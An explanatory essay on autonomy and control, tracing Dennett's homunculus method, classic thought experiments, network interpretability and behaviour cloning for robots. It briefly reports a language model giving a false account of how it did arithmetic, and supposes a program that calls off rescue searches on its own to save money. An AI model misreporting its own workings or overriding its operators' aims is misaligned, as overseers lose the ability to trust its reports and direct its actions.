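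Searle was objecting to the theory that the brain is a computer, and his objection is much weaker when applied to the drone. If the gate connects two sensors to the rotors so that the drone climbs when both sensors give a high voltage, the drone will do so whether the engineers call the gate AND or OR. Searle himself distinguishes computers from thermostats and carburettors, which we define by their physical effects, as we do controllers.

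He also says that the visual system no more computes distances than a nail computes how far to go into a board. The comparison fails for a controller because a nail, like Dennett's bullet, has nothing to correct it if the board is softer than expected. The drone does have something to correct it, and that difference does not depend on who is watching.

The objection is stronger when applied to meaning. The rescue team reads the match detector's signal as "possible person", but inside the drone the signal may only slow the rotors. Critics can accept every box in the plan and still say that only the team understands what the signal means. The decomposition therefore better supports the claim that mechanisms can take over the pilot's control than the claim that they can take over the pilot's understanding.

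### Words for people and words for parts

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the language of the method. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) explains that they accuse neuroscientists of applying psychological words to parts of an animal when the words make sense only for the whole animal. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On their view, saying that a person's brain sees or decides makes no more sense than saying that her left foot won a race.

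Dennett replied that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of a person's abilities, so the spotter only sort of sees. Figdor thinks this reply makes Dennett's theory too easy to protect. Whenever scientists attribute memory to a group of neurons, the theory's defenders can say it isn't real memory, so no finding could count against them. Sober notes that in 1978 Dennett himself called it a category mistake to apply words such as "see" and "believe" to a person's parts. Dennett and his critics were therefore closer on this point than their later quarrel suggests.

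Engineers can avoid the dispute by translating the psychological words into physical descriptions. "The spotter sees a person" becomes "a voltage goes high when a strip is 4 to 8 pixels wide and 14 to 20 pixels long", and the plan loses nothing. But nobody would know how to translate the box labelled "check that it is really a person", so trying to translate each label is a good way to find where a decomposition is unfinished.

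If Bennett and Hacker are right that no part of an animal sees, then engineers can't give a drone sight by installing a part that sees. The drone as a whole would have to be enough like an animal for the word "see" to apply to it. A complete list of its parts would not show whether it is, which is another reason a successful decomposition doesn't prove there is an agent.

### Parts with needs of their own

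By 2008, Dennett still considered his account basically right, but he regretted describing the parts as a committee, which suggested a bureaucracy with clear reporting lines. He also regretted some of the associations of the word "machine". Computer engineers keep what a component needs separate from how well it does its job. Every circuit gets its power, and software allocates processing time in an orderly queue. Dennett had come to believe that neurons compete for the energy and raw materials they need, and that the ones that form more effective networks win. He thought he had stopped dividing the homunculi into simpler parts at least one step too early.

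The neurons in Dennett's account want things only in the way that yeast cells do, so they are not the little men again. Biologists can in turn explain a cell's behaviour by its chemistry, and no neuron understands what a hiker is. A part can have needs without having the ability that the decomposition has to explain.

A brain without a "Boss Neuron" also has no overseer. In the interview with Tufts Now, Dennett compared a castle that millions of Australian termites build without a leader with the Sagrada Familia, which Antoni Gaudí designed from the top down. He said the puzzle is that Gaudí's own brain was more like the termite colony. In *Dennett Explained* (2019), an interview with Brendan Fleig-Goldstein and Daniel Friedman, he says that "emotional" signals do all the controlling in nervous systems. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, he still defends the view that the brain is a computer,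 but insists that it is very different from a desktop or a laptop.

The Recogniser's controllers compete for the rotors, but only in the orderly way that Dennett associates with computers. A controller that loses still gets as much power as before. Engineers could make losing more consequential. For example, the spotter could have three rival detectors, each with 30 milliseconds of processing time per picture. Whenever the team confirmed a find, the detector that signalled it would take 3 milliseconds from each of the others. A detector that contributed nothing would have no time left after ten finds by its rivals.

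The outcome of such a competition depends heavily on its rules. If detectors gained time for every signal, instead of only for confirmed finds, a detector that responded to every wet rock might win. Dennett makes a similar distinction when he says that neurons are still good team players, unlike cancer cells, which multiply at the body's expense.

He suspects that the orderly way a computer works explains the common feeling that it could never care about anything. He says a computer "doesn't have to care" because nothing inside it is at risk, not because silicon is the wrong material. If he is right, engineers could move all of the pilot's control into ordinary software and the drone would still not care whether it found the hiker.

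Dennett's suggestion is interesting, but he gives little evidence for it. It is hard to see why a brain cell's need for energy should make a person care about a stranger lost in a valley. The drone's three detectors can lose some of their time budgets, but that doesn't obviously make the drone care about the hiker either.

### Networks that nobody split

In *Brainstorms*, the programmer begins with a task and divides it, but engineers do not make trained neural networks this way. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. A network could learn to fly the search without anyone designing a navigator or a risk judge for it.

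Such a network poses no threat of a regress, because its lowest level consists of multiplication, addition and other simple operations. Its makers know this before training begins, but they lack an account of the levels in between. In the hand-built drone, an engineer can explain a sudden descent by saying that the match detector signalled a possible person. For a network, the engineer could list every multiplication that led to the descent, but even a complete list would not help anyone understand it. Dennett's method removes the need for a homunculus in a designed system and also explains how the ability works. A trained network's simple operations already remove the need for a homunculus, but explaining how its ability works takes a lot of research.

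Philosophers saw early that neural networks raised questions for the method, as the title of Lycan's *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP* (1991) shows. PDP, short for parallel distributed processing, was a name for neural networks at the time.

A network may perform two functions without having a separate part for each, which makes it harder to explain by simpler parts. Suppose it uses a heat reading h and a colour reading c. It could store them in two units as the sum u = h + c and the difference v = h − c. For the hiker in the green jacket, h is 0.9 and c is 0.2, so the units hold 1.1 and 0.7. Later units can recover the heat as (u + v)/2 and the colour as (u − v)/2. Neither unit is a heat detector, and damage to either would spoil both readings. A researcher would have to look at combinations of units to find this, because examining them one at a time would miss it.

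In *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, Gesell and De Brigard (2018) raise a more general doubt about Dennett's approach to the mind, which is whether scientists will ever be able to match mental terms to categories of neural activity. Similarly, the working parts of an artificial network might not correspond to anything people have a word for.

Researchers have nevertheless found some parts they can name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older language models. When it added 36 and 59, one group of components estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Later components combined the two results to give 95. This breaks arithmetic into simpler parts, much as Searle's example does, although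 nobody designed these parts.

The researchers also tested some of their findings by interfering with the network. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers identified components that represented Texas. Replacing these with components for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the components affected the answer in the expected way. However, they said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

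When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave a wrong explanation. It described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. A drone like the Reporter might similarly report a person under foil on the north bank accurately, then give a false explanation of how it had detected them.

Another result suggests that a network may not have one correct list of parts. Researchers often look for parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few components from a long list. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues compared lists of different lengths in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). The longer lists included some components that the shorter ones lacked, and others that combined simpler components. For example, a component for Einstein could be split into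 "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A job that can be divided into simple parts in several ways still doesn't need a homunculus to do it, but the way the drone does the job matters to the people who maintain it. If the rescue team wants the hand-built drone to be more careful, it can change the risk judge's limit from five metres to eight. A trained network might avoid rocks just as well without containing any single number that sets the distance, so the team would have to either retrain it or work out how it avoids rocks before changing it.

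## Earlier thought experiments about who controls a body

Dennett and Frankish's drone changes in two ways at once. Software takes over the pilot's work, and the controller moves from the ground into the aircraft. If the drone seems autonomous by the end, it is hard to tell which change made it seem so. In the 1970s philosophers began to imagine bodies controlled from unusual places, mostly to argue about minds. Their stories also help with questions about control, because in some of them only one of the two changes happens.

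### A brain in Houston

In *Where Am I?*, Dennett (1978) tells a story in which the Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead's radiation harms brains but not the rest of the body, so surgeons remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. Wherever they cut a nerve, they fit a pair of tiny radios, one on the brain's side and one on the body's, so that every signal still gets through. They tell him to think of the operation as stretching his nerves.

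Afterwards he walks to the vat and looks at his own brain. He collapses when he switches off its transmitter and recovers when a technician switches it back on. The brain in the vat is running the body, but he cannot bring himself to think "here I am, in the vat", because he seems to be standing outside it.

In Dennett's "Where Am I?", surgeons move his brain to a vat, where it continues to control his body by radio. Most readers will feel that Dennett is still in charge, since he decides to walk to the vat. But Dennett later defined autonomy as local or internal control. If "internal" means inside the body, the operation ended his body's autonomy.

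One possible reply is that a person is wherever his brain is. Dennett would then be in the vat, controlling his body remotely, as a pilot controls a drone. He tests this by imagining that he travels to California and robs a bank. If Texas locked up his brain but left his body free to take a boat to Rio, he would consider himself free. This suggests to him that a person is wherever his point of view is.

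He also sees a difficulty with that. Workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms, as Goertz's operators did, can feel the weight and slipperiness of a container through the metal fingers. They can shift their point of view into the sealed chamber and back, but it would be far-fetched to say that they travel there. An operator's sense of being inside the machine is therefore poor evidence of where the controller is.

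In the story, the time lag between brain and body spoils Dennett's coordination once the two are more than a few miles apart. Dennett exaggerates the effect of distance. Houston is about 700 kilometres from Tulsa, and a radio signal can make the round trip in under 5 milliseconds. Real equipment would add to that, but the delay from distance alone would be much shorter than the 20 milliseconds at which ROKVISS's operators could still feel the forces on the robot arm.

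Losing the radio link does far more damage. As the radios fail one after another under Tulsa, the narrator loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and then his sight. When the last radio fails, he seems to himself to be in Houston without a body. The body in the tunnel still breathes and its heart still beats, much as a drone hovers after losing its pilot, but it cannot continue dismantling the warhead.

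The team gives him a new body, and he visits the vat again. This time he switches off the transmitter and nothing happens. The project director explains that the team had built a computer copy of his brain, called Hubert, and fed it the same signals as the original. For weeks the two gave identical outputs, and now Hubert controls the body. A master switch selects which of them is connected, and he can flip it in the middle of a sentence without interrupting himself.

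Here the controller changes while its location stays much the same, since both the brain and the computer are in the laboratory. Whichever one is disconnected still receives everything the body senses and still issues commands. As long as the two agree, the body does exactly what the disconnected one commands, but the connected one causes the movement. If the disconnected one issued a different command, the body would not follow it. The spare brain therefore controls nothing, even though it gets all the feedback. Dennett's bullet also controls nothing, but it flies without any feedback.

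At the end of the lecture in which he tells this story, Dennett flips the switch for the audience, and the spare, now in control of the body, cries out in relief. The brain and the computer had fallen slightly out of step two weeks earlier, and the difference had grown. Since then the spare had been hearing its own voice say things it didn't mean. "You'd scratch our itches, but not the way I would have," it complains to the one that had been in control.

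Two flight computers on the same drone can come to give very different commands even when both work properly, because only one of them can act on its readings. Suppose each computer corrects for steady wind by keeping a running total of the position errors it reads and adding a tenth of that total to its usual correction, and suppose their sensors disagree by 10 centimetres. The computer in charge steers until its own reading is zero. The spare then reads an error of 10 centimetres east at every step and cannot correct it, so its total grows by 10 centimetres each time. After a thousand steps the total is 100 metres too high, and if the spare took over, its first command would send the drone about 10 metres too far west.

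Flipping Dennett's switch made no noticeable difference until the brain and its computer copy drifted out of sync. From then on, the switch determined whose intentions the body carried out, although neither controller had moved. The story therefore gives some reason to think that what matters is which controller is connected, and that its distance from the body matters only because it can cause delays and broken links.

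### The man inside the robot

In John Searle's best-known thought experiment, a person takes over the work of a computer. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against what Searle called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was software by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the software could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

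Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. People outside call some of the incoming characters a story and others questions, and they find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, and he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

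Some researchers at Yale suggested that the computer would understand what its symbols were about if it sat inside a robot and operated a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that this conceded part of his case, because it added causal connections with the world to the manipulation of symbols, and that it would not help. He imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. He doesn't know that some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, or that some of those he hands out drive the motors. "I am the robot's homunculus," he writes, but one who doesn't know what is going on. In his view, the robot has no beliefs or intentions either, and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

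Searle's question was about understanding, and the question of who controls the robot has a different answer. Suppose the man is in the search drone, with cards to match. When a card with a triangle arrives, he follows the book and posts one with two dots. The triangle means that the drone has drifted 12 metres east, and the dots make it fly 6 metres west. He produces every movement, but he could not fly the drone home if he wanted to, because he doesn't know that there is a drone. If a mistake in the book sent the drone into a cliff, he would have no way of noticing, and the most he could do is stop work.

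The drone's controller is therefore the man and the book together, not the man alone. The main objection to Searle, which he calls the systems reply, has the same form. Its supporters, whom he places at Berkeley, say that the man is only part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle replies that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also objects that his opponents have no independent reason to credit the system with understanding. If processing information were enough for understanding, he says, his stomach would understand things too.

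The chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* gives a reply to Searle that combines the system with the robot. It starts with a man called Tex and his rule book in a room in Dallas. At that point the chapter agrees with Searle, because a system that can respond to sentences but not to books can't know what the word "book" stands for. Then a robot radios Tex what its cameras and microphones pick up, and his answers move it. The rules are detailed enough to match the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. When the robot enters Kowloon, Tex may never have heard of the place, but someone called Lin, who consists of the book, parts of Tex's brain, the radio and the robot, believes she is arriving there.

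If Tex memorised the rules, two people would share one brain. The chapter compares this with an Apple computer that imitates a Windows machine. The Apple system does all the calculating but cannot report which menus the imitation Windows is displaying.

This seems a good answer to the claim that whatever is true of the man must be true of the system. It doesn't prove that Lin understands anything, and someone who shares Searle's view will say that she is only a very elaborate pattern in what Tex does. But the reply doesn't have to prove as much to apply to control. Even Searle would presumably agree that the robot avoids the traffic in Kowloon, that Tex isn't trying to avoid it, and that the robot's success in avoiding it depends on the rules as much as on Tex.

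### A body run by a nation

Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* argues against functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of its role, meaning its causes and effects. On a toy version of the theory, pain is whatever state results from damaged skin and produces worry and a cry of "ouch". Block points out that one could easily build a machine that has artificial skin, a recorded "ouch" and states that fit this description, but has no pain. Functionalists hope that a much richer description would fit only real pain.

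Block's test uses a machine table, which lists what a system does for each combination of state and input. His example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten).

| Coin | Nothing paid so far | Five cents paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing; remember the five cents | Give a Coke; start again |
| Dime | Give a Coke; start again | Give a Coke and a nickel; start again |

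Four people could run this machine, each handling one square of its table. Block imagines a body that looks human and has a crowd of little men in its head, each handling one square of a table that describes a human being. A card on a noticeboard shows the present state. If the card reads G and the light for input 17 comes on, one man, who may never do anything else, presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

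In the larger version, the government of China persuades a billion citizens to take over from the little men for an hour. Two-way radios connect the citizens to each other and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state to everyone. Together the citizens do the work of a brain, but none of them needs to know what the body is doing. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt whether such a system has any experiences, while functionalism would imply that it has the same experiences as the person whose table it follows.

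A billion people handling one square each would be too few for a system with thirty on-off sensors. The sensors have 2³⁰ possible combinations, which is more than a billion, even if the system has only one internal state. In the version in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, each citizen instead does the job of one neuron, dialling certain telephone numbers when calls come in from certain others. That version needs fewer people, but still more than China has.

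The usual reply is that the doubt comes from the system's size, because we cannot see a billion people as a single thing. An intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain would have the same trouble, and might conclude that nothing so spread out could think. Block admits that intuitions are suspect here, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look as if it could have experiences either. But he says that each of us knows brains can have experiences, while nobody knows this about nations. He adds that people designed the nation-run body to imitate us. Its winces are therefore weak evidence of pain, because the design already explains them. A drone whose makers copied a pilot's habits would raise the same problem.

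Someone might also object that a billion people with radios would be too slow to have a mind. Block sees no reason why speed should matter, and imagines intelligent beings so slow that we could follow their conversations only through time-lapse photography. He may be right about minds, but a controller has to keep up with what it controls. An android that slips on ice hits the ground in about a second, so if the citizens need a minute to respond, their order to put out a hand will come too late.

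Block also has to explain what belongs to his system. A flood on the Yangtze would disrupt the citizens' nervous systems and wreck the simulation, even if it never touched the artificial body. One could object that the flood is therefore an input missing from the machine table. Block answers that whoever defines the system decides which signals count as inputs. He counts only nerve signals in the artificial body, so he treats the flood as a breakdown, like one caused by a saboteur jamming something into a computer. He says that describing an object by a machine table "draws a line between the inside and the outside", and other descriptions of the same object draw that line elsewhere.

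### The same program on the ground and in the air

If the search drone's autonomy depends on having its controller inside, we need to draw such a line for the drone too. The rescue team could fly it over the valley in three ways. In the first, a small pilot flies it from on board. In the second, a program on a computer in the team's van flies it by radio. In the third, the same program runs on the same computer, but the team has bolted the computer to the aircraft. The table below shows where the control comes from in each case, depending on where we draw the line.

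| What counts as the system | Pilot on board | Program in the van | Same program on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft and everything in it | Local | Remote | Local |
| The aircraft and its equipment, but not people | Remote | Remote | Local |
| The aircraft and whatever is flying it | Local | Local | Local |

The last row applies "autonomous" too broadly. Any drone and its remote pilot together form a system that contains its own controller, so every controlled thing would count as autonomous and the word would no longer distinguish some systems from others.

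If the system's boundary is drawn around the aircraft, which seems the natural place, then oddly the team could make the drone autonomous just by moving the computer aboard, without changing the program. If the radio delay were negligible and the link never failed, the drone would search the same squares and find the same hikers before and after the move. According to *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a functionalist can hardly care whether the computer that runs an android is in its body or communicates with it by radio. Someone interested in control seems to have no more reason to care, apart from the practical risk that the link will be slow or that somebody will cut it.

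The case is stranger if the computer flies two drones over neighbouring valleys from on board one of them. The drone carrying it is under local control and the other is under remote control, although the program controls both in the same way. Once the computer had been transferred to the second drone, it might even allow the first drone's battery to run out. If anything here controls itself, the best candidate is the system made up of the computer and both drones.

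The boundary of a real drone isn't clear either, because some of what it needs to act is usually outside the aircraft. Clarke (2013) calls a drone "a flying computer" and describes its dependence on data and commands from the ground, from satellites and perhaps from other aircraft.

Wheeler says that, to a first approximation, a thing lacks autonomy if "external causal forces" control its behaviour or destiny. "External", like "local", depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Once someone has drawn it, whether the corrections come from inside is a matter of fact, but that fact can't determine where the boundary should be.

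Dennett and Frankish's own aim suggests a test of autonomy that doesn't depend on where the controls are. In the Amherst lecture, Dennett describes putting all of the pilot's controls on board so that the drone "is no longer under the control of any agent but itself". This combines two conditions, that the controls are on board and that no other agent is using them. A pilot squeezed on board meets ​only the first, since all the controls are in the aircraft but another agent is using them. When the program is in the van, there may be no other agent at all, even though the controls are outside the aircraft. The second condition is a much more plausible test of autonomy than the first.

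If the program is good enough to make the drone an agent once installed on board, perhaps the program is already an agent while it runs in the van, and the drone is merely its tool. Alternatively, the computer in the van and the drone might be one agent in two places. In *Where Am I?*, Dennett at one point decides that he is in two places at once, as someone can stand with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island.

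A plausible reason not to say the same of a human pilot and a drone is that the pilot has other concerns. The pilot goes home after the search and would still have their own plans if the drone crashed, while the program in the van has no other body and nothing else to do. On this view, the boundary should include both the controller and the body when the controller has no aims apart from what it does with that body. A program that also managed the team's budget, and sometimes called off searches to save money, would look more like a separate agent.

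*Four Challenges to Functionalism* implicitly draws a similar distinction between a remote computer and a remote puppeteer. In the chapter, the distance between an android and its computer hardly matters, but it matters a great deal that distant puppeteers produce the apparently normal behaviour of a woman called Jane. A view that ties having a mind to the inner causes of behaviour would deny that Jane has a mind like ours. The puppeteers need not be further away than the android's computer, but they are people with purposes of their own, which Jane's movements serve.

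Block also invented another creature, now known as Blockhead, which is controlled locally but in his view is no more intelligent than a toaster. A chip in its head lists a response to every possible sequence of inputs over a lifetime, so it behaves just as an intelligent person would. According to the chapter, Blockhead isn't intelligent because its later responses don't grow out of its earlier ones as thoughts do. They were all on the chip from the start, and its history only determines which one comes next.

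Nobody could build a chip with an entry for every possible flight. If a drone distinguished ten situations every second, covering every possible flight of 100 seconds would take 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if such a chip did fly the search drone, each response would depend on the latest sensor readings, and all the corrections would come from on board. The drone would therefore be fully autonomous under the definition of autonomy as local control. Anyone who finds this hard to accept must want the definition to include how the controller works, or what it works for, as well as where it is.

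### Intuition pumps

Dennett was suspicious of thought experiments that persuade too easily. In a conversation with Frankish about consciousness, he discusses Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Many people feel sure that she would learn something new on seeing red, and conclude that the physical facts leave something out. Dennett calls the story astonishingly successful in some ways, but says it is "an intuition pump", which leads people to a conclusion by making it feel obvious, and "not really a formal argument".

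One can test such a story by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. The man is the only part of Searle's robot that readers can imagine asking whether it understands, so his "no" sounds like the answer for the whole robot. If clockwork turned the pages and posted the cards instead, the rules and movements would be the same, but there would be no man to say he doesn't understand, and the reader would again face the original question of whether a machine can understand.

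*Where Am I?* depends on its details just as much. Dennett tells it in the first person, using the same "I" through the surgery, the new body and the switch to Hubert, so he seems to survive them all. The same events could also be described as technicians disconnecting a man's brain and using a program to walk a stranger's body to a lecture, which sounds like puppetry. This weakens the story as evidence about who survives, but the disconnected brain's commands have no effect in either version.

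The drone is also an intuition pump. The word "emancipation" refers to freeing slaves, so it suggests that there was somebody in the drone to set free. The stages are also small, and the drone becomes more capable as the pilot's work moves on board, so it is easy to credit the move with the effects of the added abilities. The two can be separated by supposing that the Ruminator's software stays in the van. The drone would still remember earlier searches, examine its own reactions and choose the nearest bend in the river exactly as before. Yet if autonomy is local control, it would not be autonomous, while the much simpler Recogniser would be, because its fixed detectors are on the aircraft.

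## Copying an operator's behaviour into software

Engineers can replace an operator without working out how the operator does the job. They record a person controlling a robot, then train a neural network to give the same commands in the same situations. This is about as literal as a transfer of control can be, because the software learns its behaviour from the person it replaces. It also tests the premise that onboard mechanisms can do everything the drone's pilot did.

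### From demonstrations to commands

Engineers call this method behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as the simplest way to learn by imitation. A neural network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed, much as another network might learn to identify the animal in a photograph. The method suits jobs such as grasping, which people can easily demonstrate but find hard to score with a formula.

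*Phone2Act* (2026) presents a cheap system for controlling robots with a phone and shows the steps on a small scale. A person operates a robot arm while the system records the camera images and the person's command 50 times a second. Each command consists of seven numbers, six for the gripper's position and angle and one for whether it is open or closed.

The researchers then took a vision-language-action model that Nvidia had already trained on other robot data. The model takes camera pictures and a written instruction and produces motor commands, ten at a time. The researchers left the language part unchanged and adjusted the parts that process pictures and generate movements until the model's commands came close to the operator's.

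They tested the network in two ways. In the open-loop test, they gave it recordings it had not trained on and compared its commands with the operator's. The arm does not move in this test, so a wrong command has no effect on the next picture. In the second test, the network controlled the real arm, which had to pick up a ball and put it in a basket. It succeeded in 9 trials out of 10. With so few trials, an arm that succeeded only 60 per cent of the time would still do at least this well about one time in twenty.

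The open-loop test measures only whether the network's commands match the operator's. On the real arm, each command changes what the camera records next, so the network has to deal with the results of its own errors.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the rescue team's pilot is holding the drone over the bridge while a steady wind pushes it a metre east at every step. The pilot corrects half of the error shown on the screen. The drone starts on its spot, drifts, and settles 2 metres to the east, where a correction of 1 metre cancels the wind. The recordings cover positions from 0 to 2 metres off. A very simple copy of the pilot could find the recorded picture most like the present one and repeat its command, a method that would make no errors on the pilot's own recordings.

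Suppose the copy is flying the drone 2 metres off its spot when it mistakes a shadow for the bridge and moves 2 metres east. With the wind's push, the drone is now 5 metres off. The pilot would first correct by 2.5 metres and have the drone within 2.4 metres of its spot after three steps. The copy's nearest match is the picture from 2 metres off, so it repeats the 1-metre correction the pilot made there, which only cancels the wind. The drone stays 5 metres off for the rest of the flight, unless the copy makes another mistake of the same kind, which would put it 8 metres off.

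A neural network doesn't look up pictures in this way, and it may extend the pilot's rule correctly to larger errors. But the pilot was never 5 metres off, so the recordings contain no example of returning from there. A skilled operator can make this problem worse, because recordings with few mistakes also contain few recoveries.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the copy's error rate, meaning how often its command differs from the operator's, averaged over the situations that the operator met. The copy's expected total cost is then higher than the operator's by at most

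T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so a copy that agrees with the operator 99.9 per cent of the time can still lose 10 of the 100 possible points.

The square appears because ε is an average, and the mistakes may all come when they do the most damage. For example, a copy might get the first command wrong in one flight out of ten and make no other mistakes in situations the pilot met. Averaged over 100 steps, its error rate is 0.001. If the wrong first command ruins the whole flight, the copy loses 100 points, so its expected loss is 10 points per flight. If the same error rate were spread evenly across the steps, later mistakes would ruin fewer steps, and the expected loss would be about 4.9 points.

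Real tasks can be much longer than 100 steps. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot arm trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task had 800 to 1,200 control steps to press a button, shelve a book or put down a drink. With 800 steps and the same error rate, the bound is 640 points out of 800, which guarantees very little.

Grouping commands into chunks of 25 reduces 800 steps to 32 decisions. If the network got one chunk in a thousand wrong, the bound would be about 1 point out of 32. This only helps if the network gets a whole chunk right more often than it would get 25 separate commands right. A robot that finishes each chunk before looking again also loses some feedback, as if its link were slow. Chunking still seems worthwhile on some tasks. *RL Token* (2026), which compares ways of improving a robot's precise movements through practice, found that methods choosing one action at a time performed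 poorly.

### Asking the operator about the copy's mistakes

If the operator's recordings don't cover the situations that the copy gets into, the engineers can go back and ask about those situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

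1. Train a copy on recordings of the operator.
2. Let the copy control the machine, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the operator which command would have been right in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy, and repeat.

In early rounds, the engineers can let the operator give some of the commands, so that a poor first copy doesn't keep putting the machine in situations that a better one would never reach. They keep whichever copy does best in a final check.

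For the drone over the bridge, the pilot would look at the pictures taken 5 metres off and answer "2.5 metres west". The next copy would then fly back to 3.5 metres, where it might get stuck again because the pilot had not yet given a command for that distance. The pilot would supply one in a further round.

If the copy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its expected extra cost is at most

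uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1u. If the pilot can always undo a mistake by adding 3 points to the total cost, u is 3 and the bound is 0.3. If a wrong command can send the drone into a cliff, which no pilot can undo, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is then 10 again.

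The comparison between 10 and 0.1u slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. Its full guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task, and ε is now the error rate in the situations the copy itself gets into, where a low rate may be harder to achieve. DAgger did better than earlier procedures at steering a car in the game *Super Tux Kart*, where it imitated a human expert, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program.

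DAgger captures the operator's knowledge of how to correct errors, which a recording of good work leaves out. The pilot already knew what to do at 5 metres off, but never had to use that knowledge in a steady flight. Anyone who listed the pilot's functions by watching successful flights would miss it too.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

For years, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that behaviour cloning was fundamentally worse than methods that consult the operator during training. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the difference comes from how the copy is trained and analysed.

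The classic analysis considers only whether each command matches the operator's. Foster and colleagues studied training with logarithmic loss, where the network assigns a probability to every possible command. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the command the operator actually chose. It is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The penalties for a flight add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the pilot's entire sequence of commands, so training fits the network to whole flights as well as to separate steps.

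They proved that, under this kind of training, the network's total shortfall in reward relative to the operator grows only in proportion to the length of the task. This requires that the operator always give the same command in the same situation, that the network use one set of weights for every step, and that some setting of those weights reproduce the operator exactly. A task twice as long then needs about twice as many demonstrations to keep the total shortfall the same, compared with four times as many under the older analysis. If the total reward also has a fixed cap regardless of task length, the bound on the shortfall no longer depends on length. Under these conditions, consulting the operator during training has no general advantage.

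In tests of the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the copy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. But the experts being copied were themselves trained programs, which a network can presumably imitate well.

A human pilot meets the conditions less fully. If the rescue team radios that the hiker is wearing green, the pilot will start going down to look at green patches ignored an hour earlier. The same picture now leads to different commands because of a message that a copy trained only on the camera's pictures never receives, so no setting of the copy's weights will reproduce the pilot. Foster and colleagues also proved that quadratic growth can remain when the expert's commands vary at random, although it may disappear if mistakes are easy to recover from. They expect that behaviour cloning is often unstable in practice, and that existing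 theory is too coarse to explain why.

So copying can avoid growing error, but one condition is that the copy has access to whatever the operator's decisions depended on. A recording of camera images and stick movements doesn't guarantee that access.

### Robots that practise

Many robots now start by copying operators and then improve by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the results of its own attempts. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) compares the two stages on four tasks, with 40 to 200 demonstrations for each. A robot that had only imitated people succeeded in 43.4 per cent of trials on average, and reinforcement learning raised the average to 75.1 per cent. The gain was largest on a task with a cup, where success rose from 33.3 to 83.3 per cent, and smallest on one with a toy duck, where imitation alone had already reached 95 per cent.

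A larger example is *π∗0.6*, in which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They first trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of the particular task, and then had the robot practise.

A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The scoring took off one point for every step and many more for a failure, so a quick success scored best. A second network learned to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remained until success. Roughly speaking, a movement was labelled "positive" if it left the robot better placed than this network had predicted. The main network then trained on all the movements and their labels. When the researchers put the robot to work, they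 set the label to "positive" so that it would produce good movements.

The robot practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, with nobody correcting it. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after the first round, and by the end it folded 50 per cent more items per hour than before practising. Boxes were harder, and each round included 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator intervened. After two rounds, the robot folded and labelled about 90 per cent of the boxes within the ten minutes allowed. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight.

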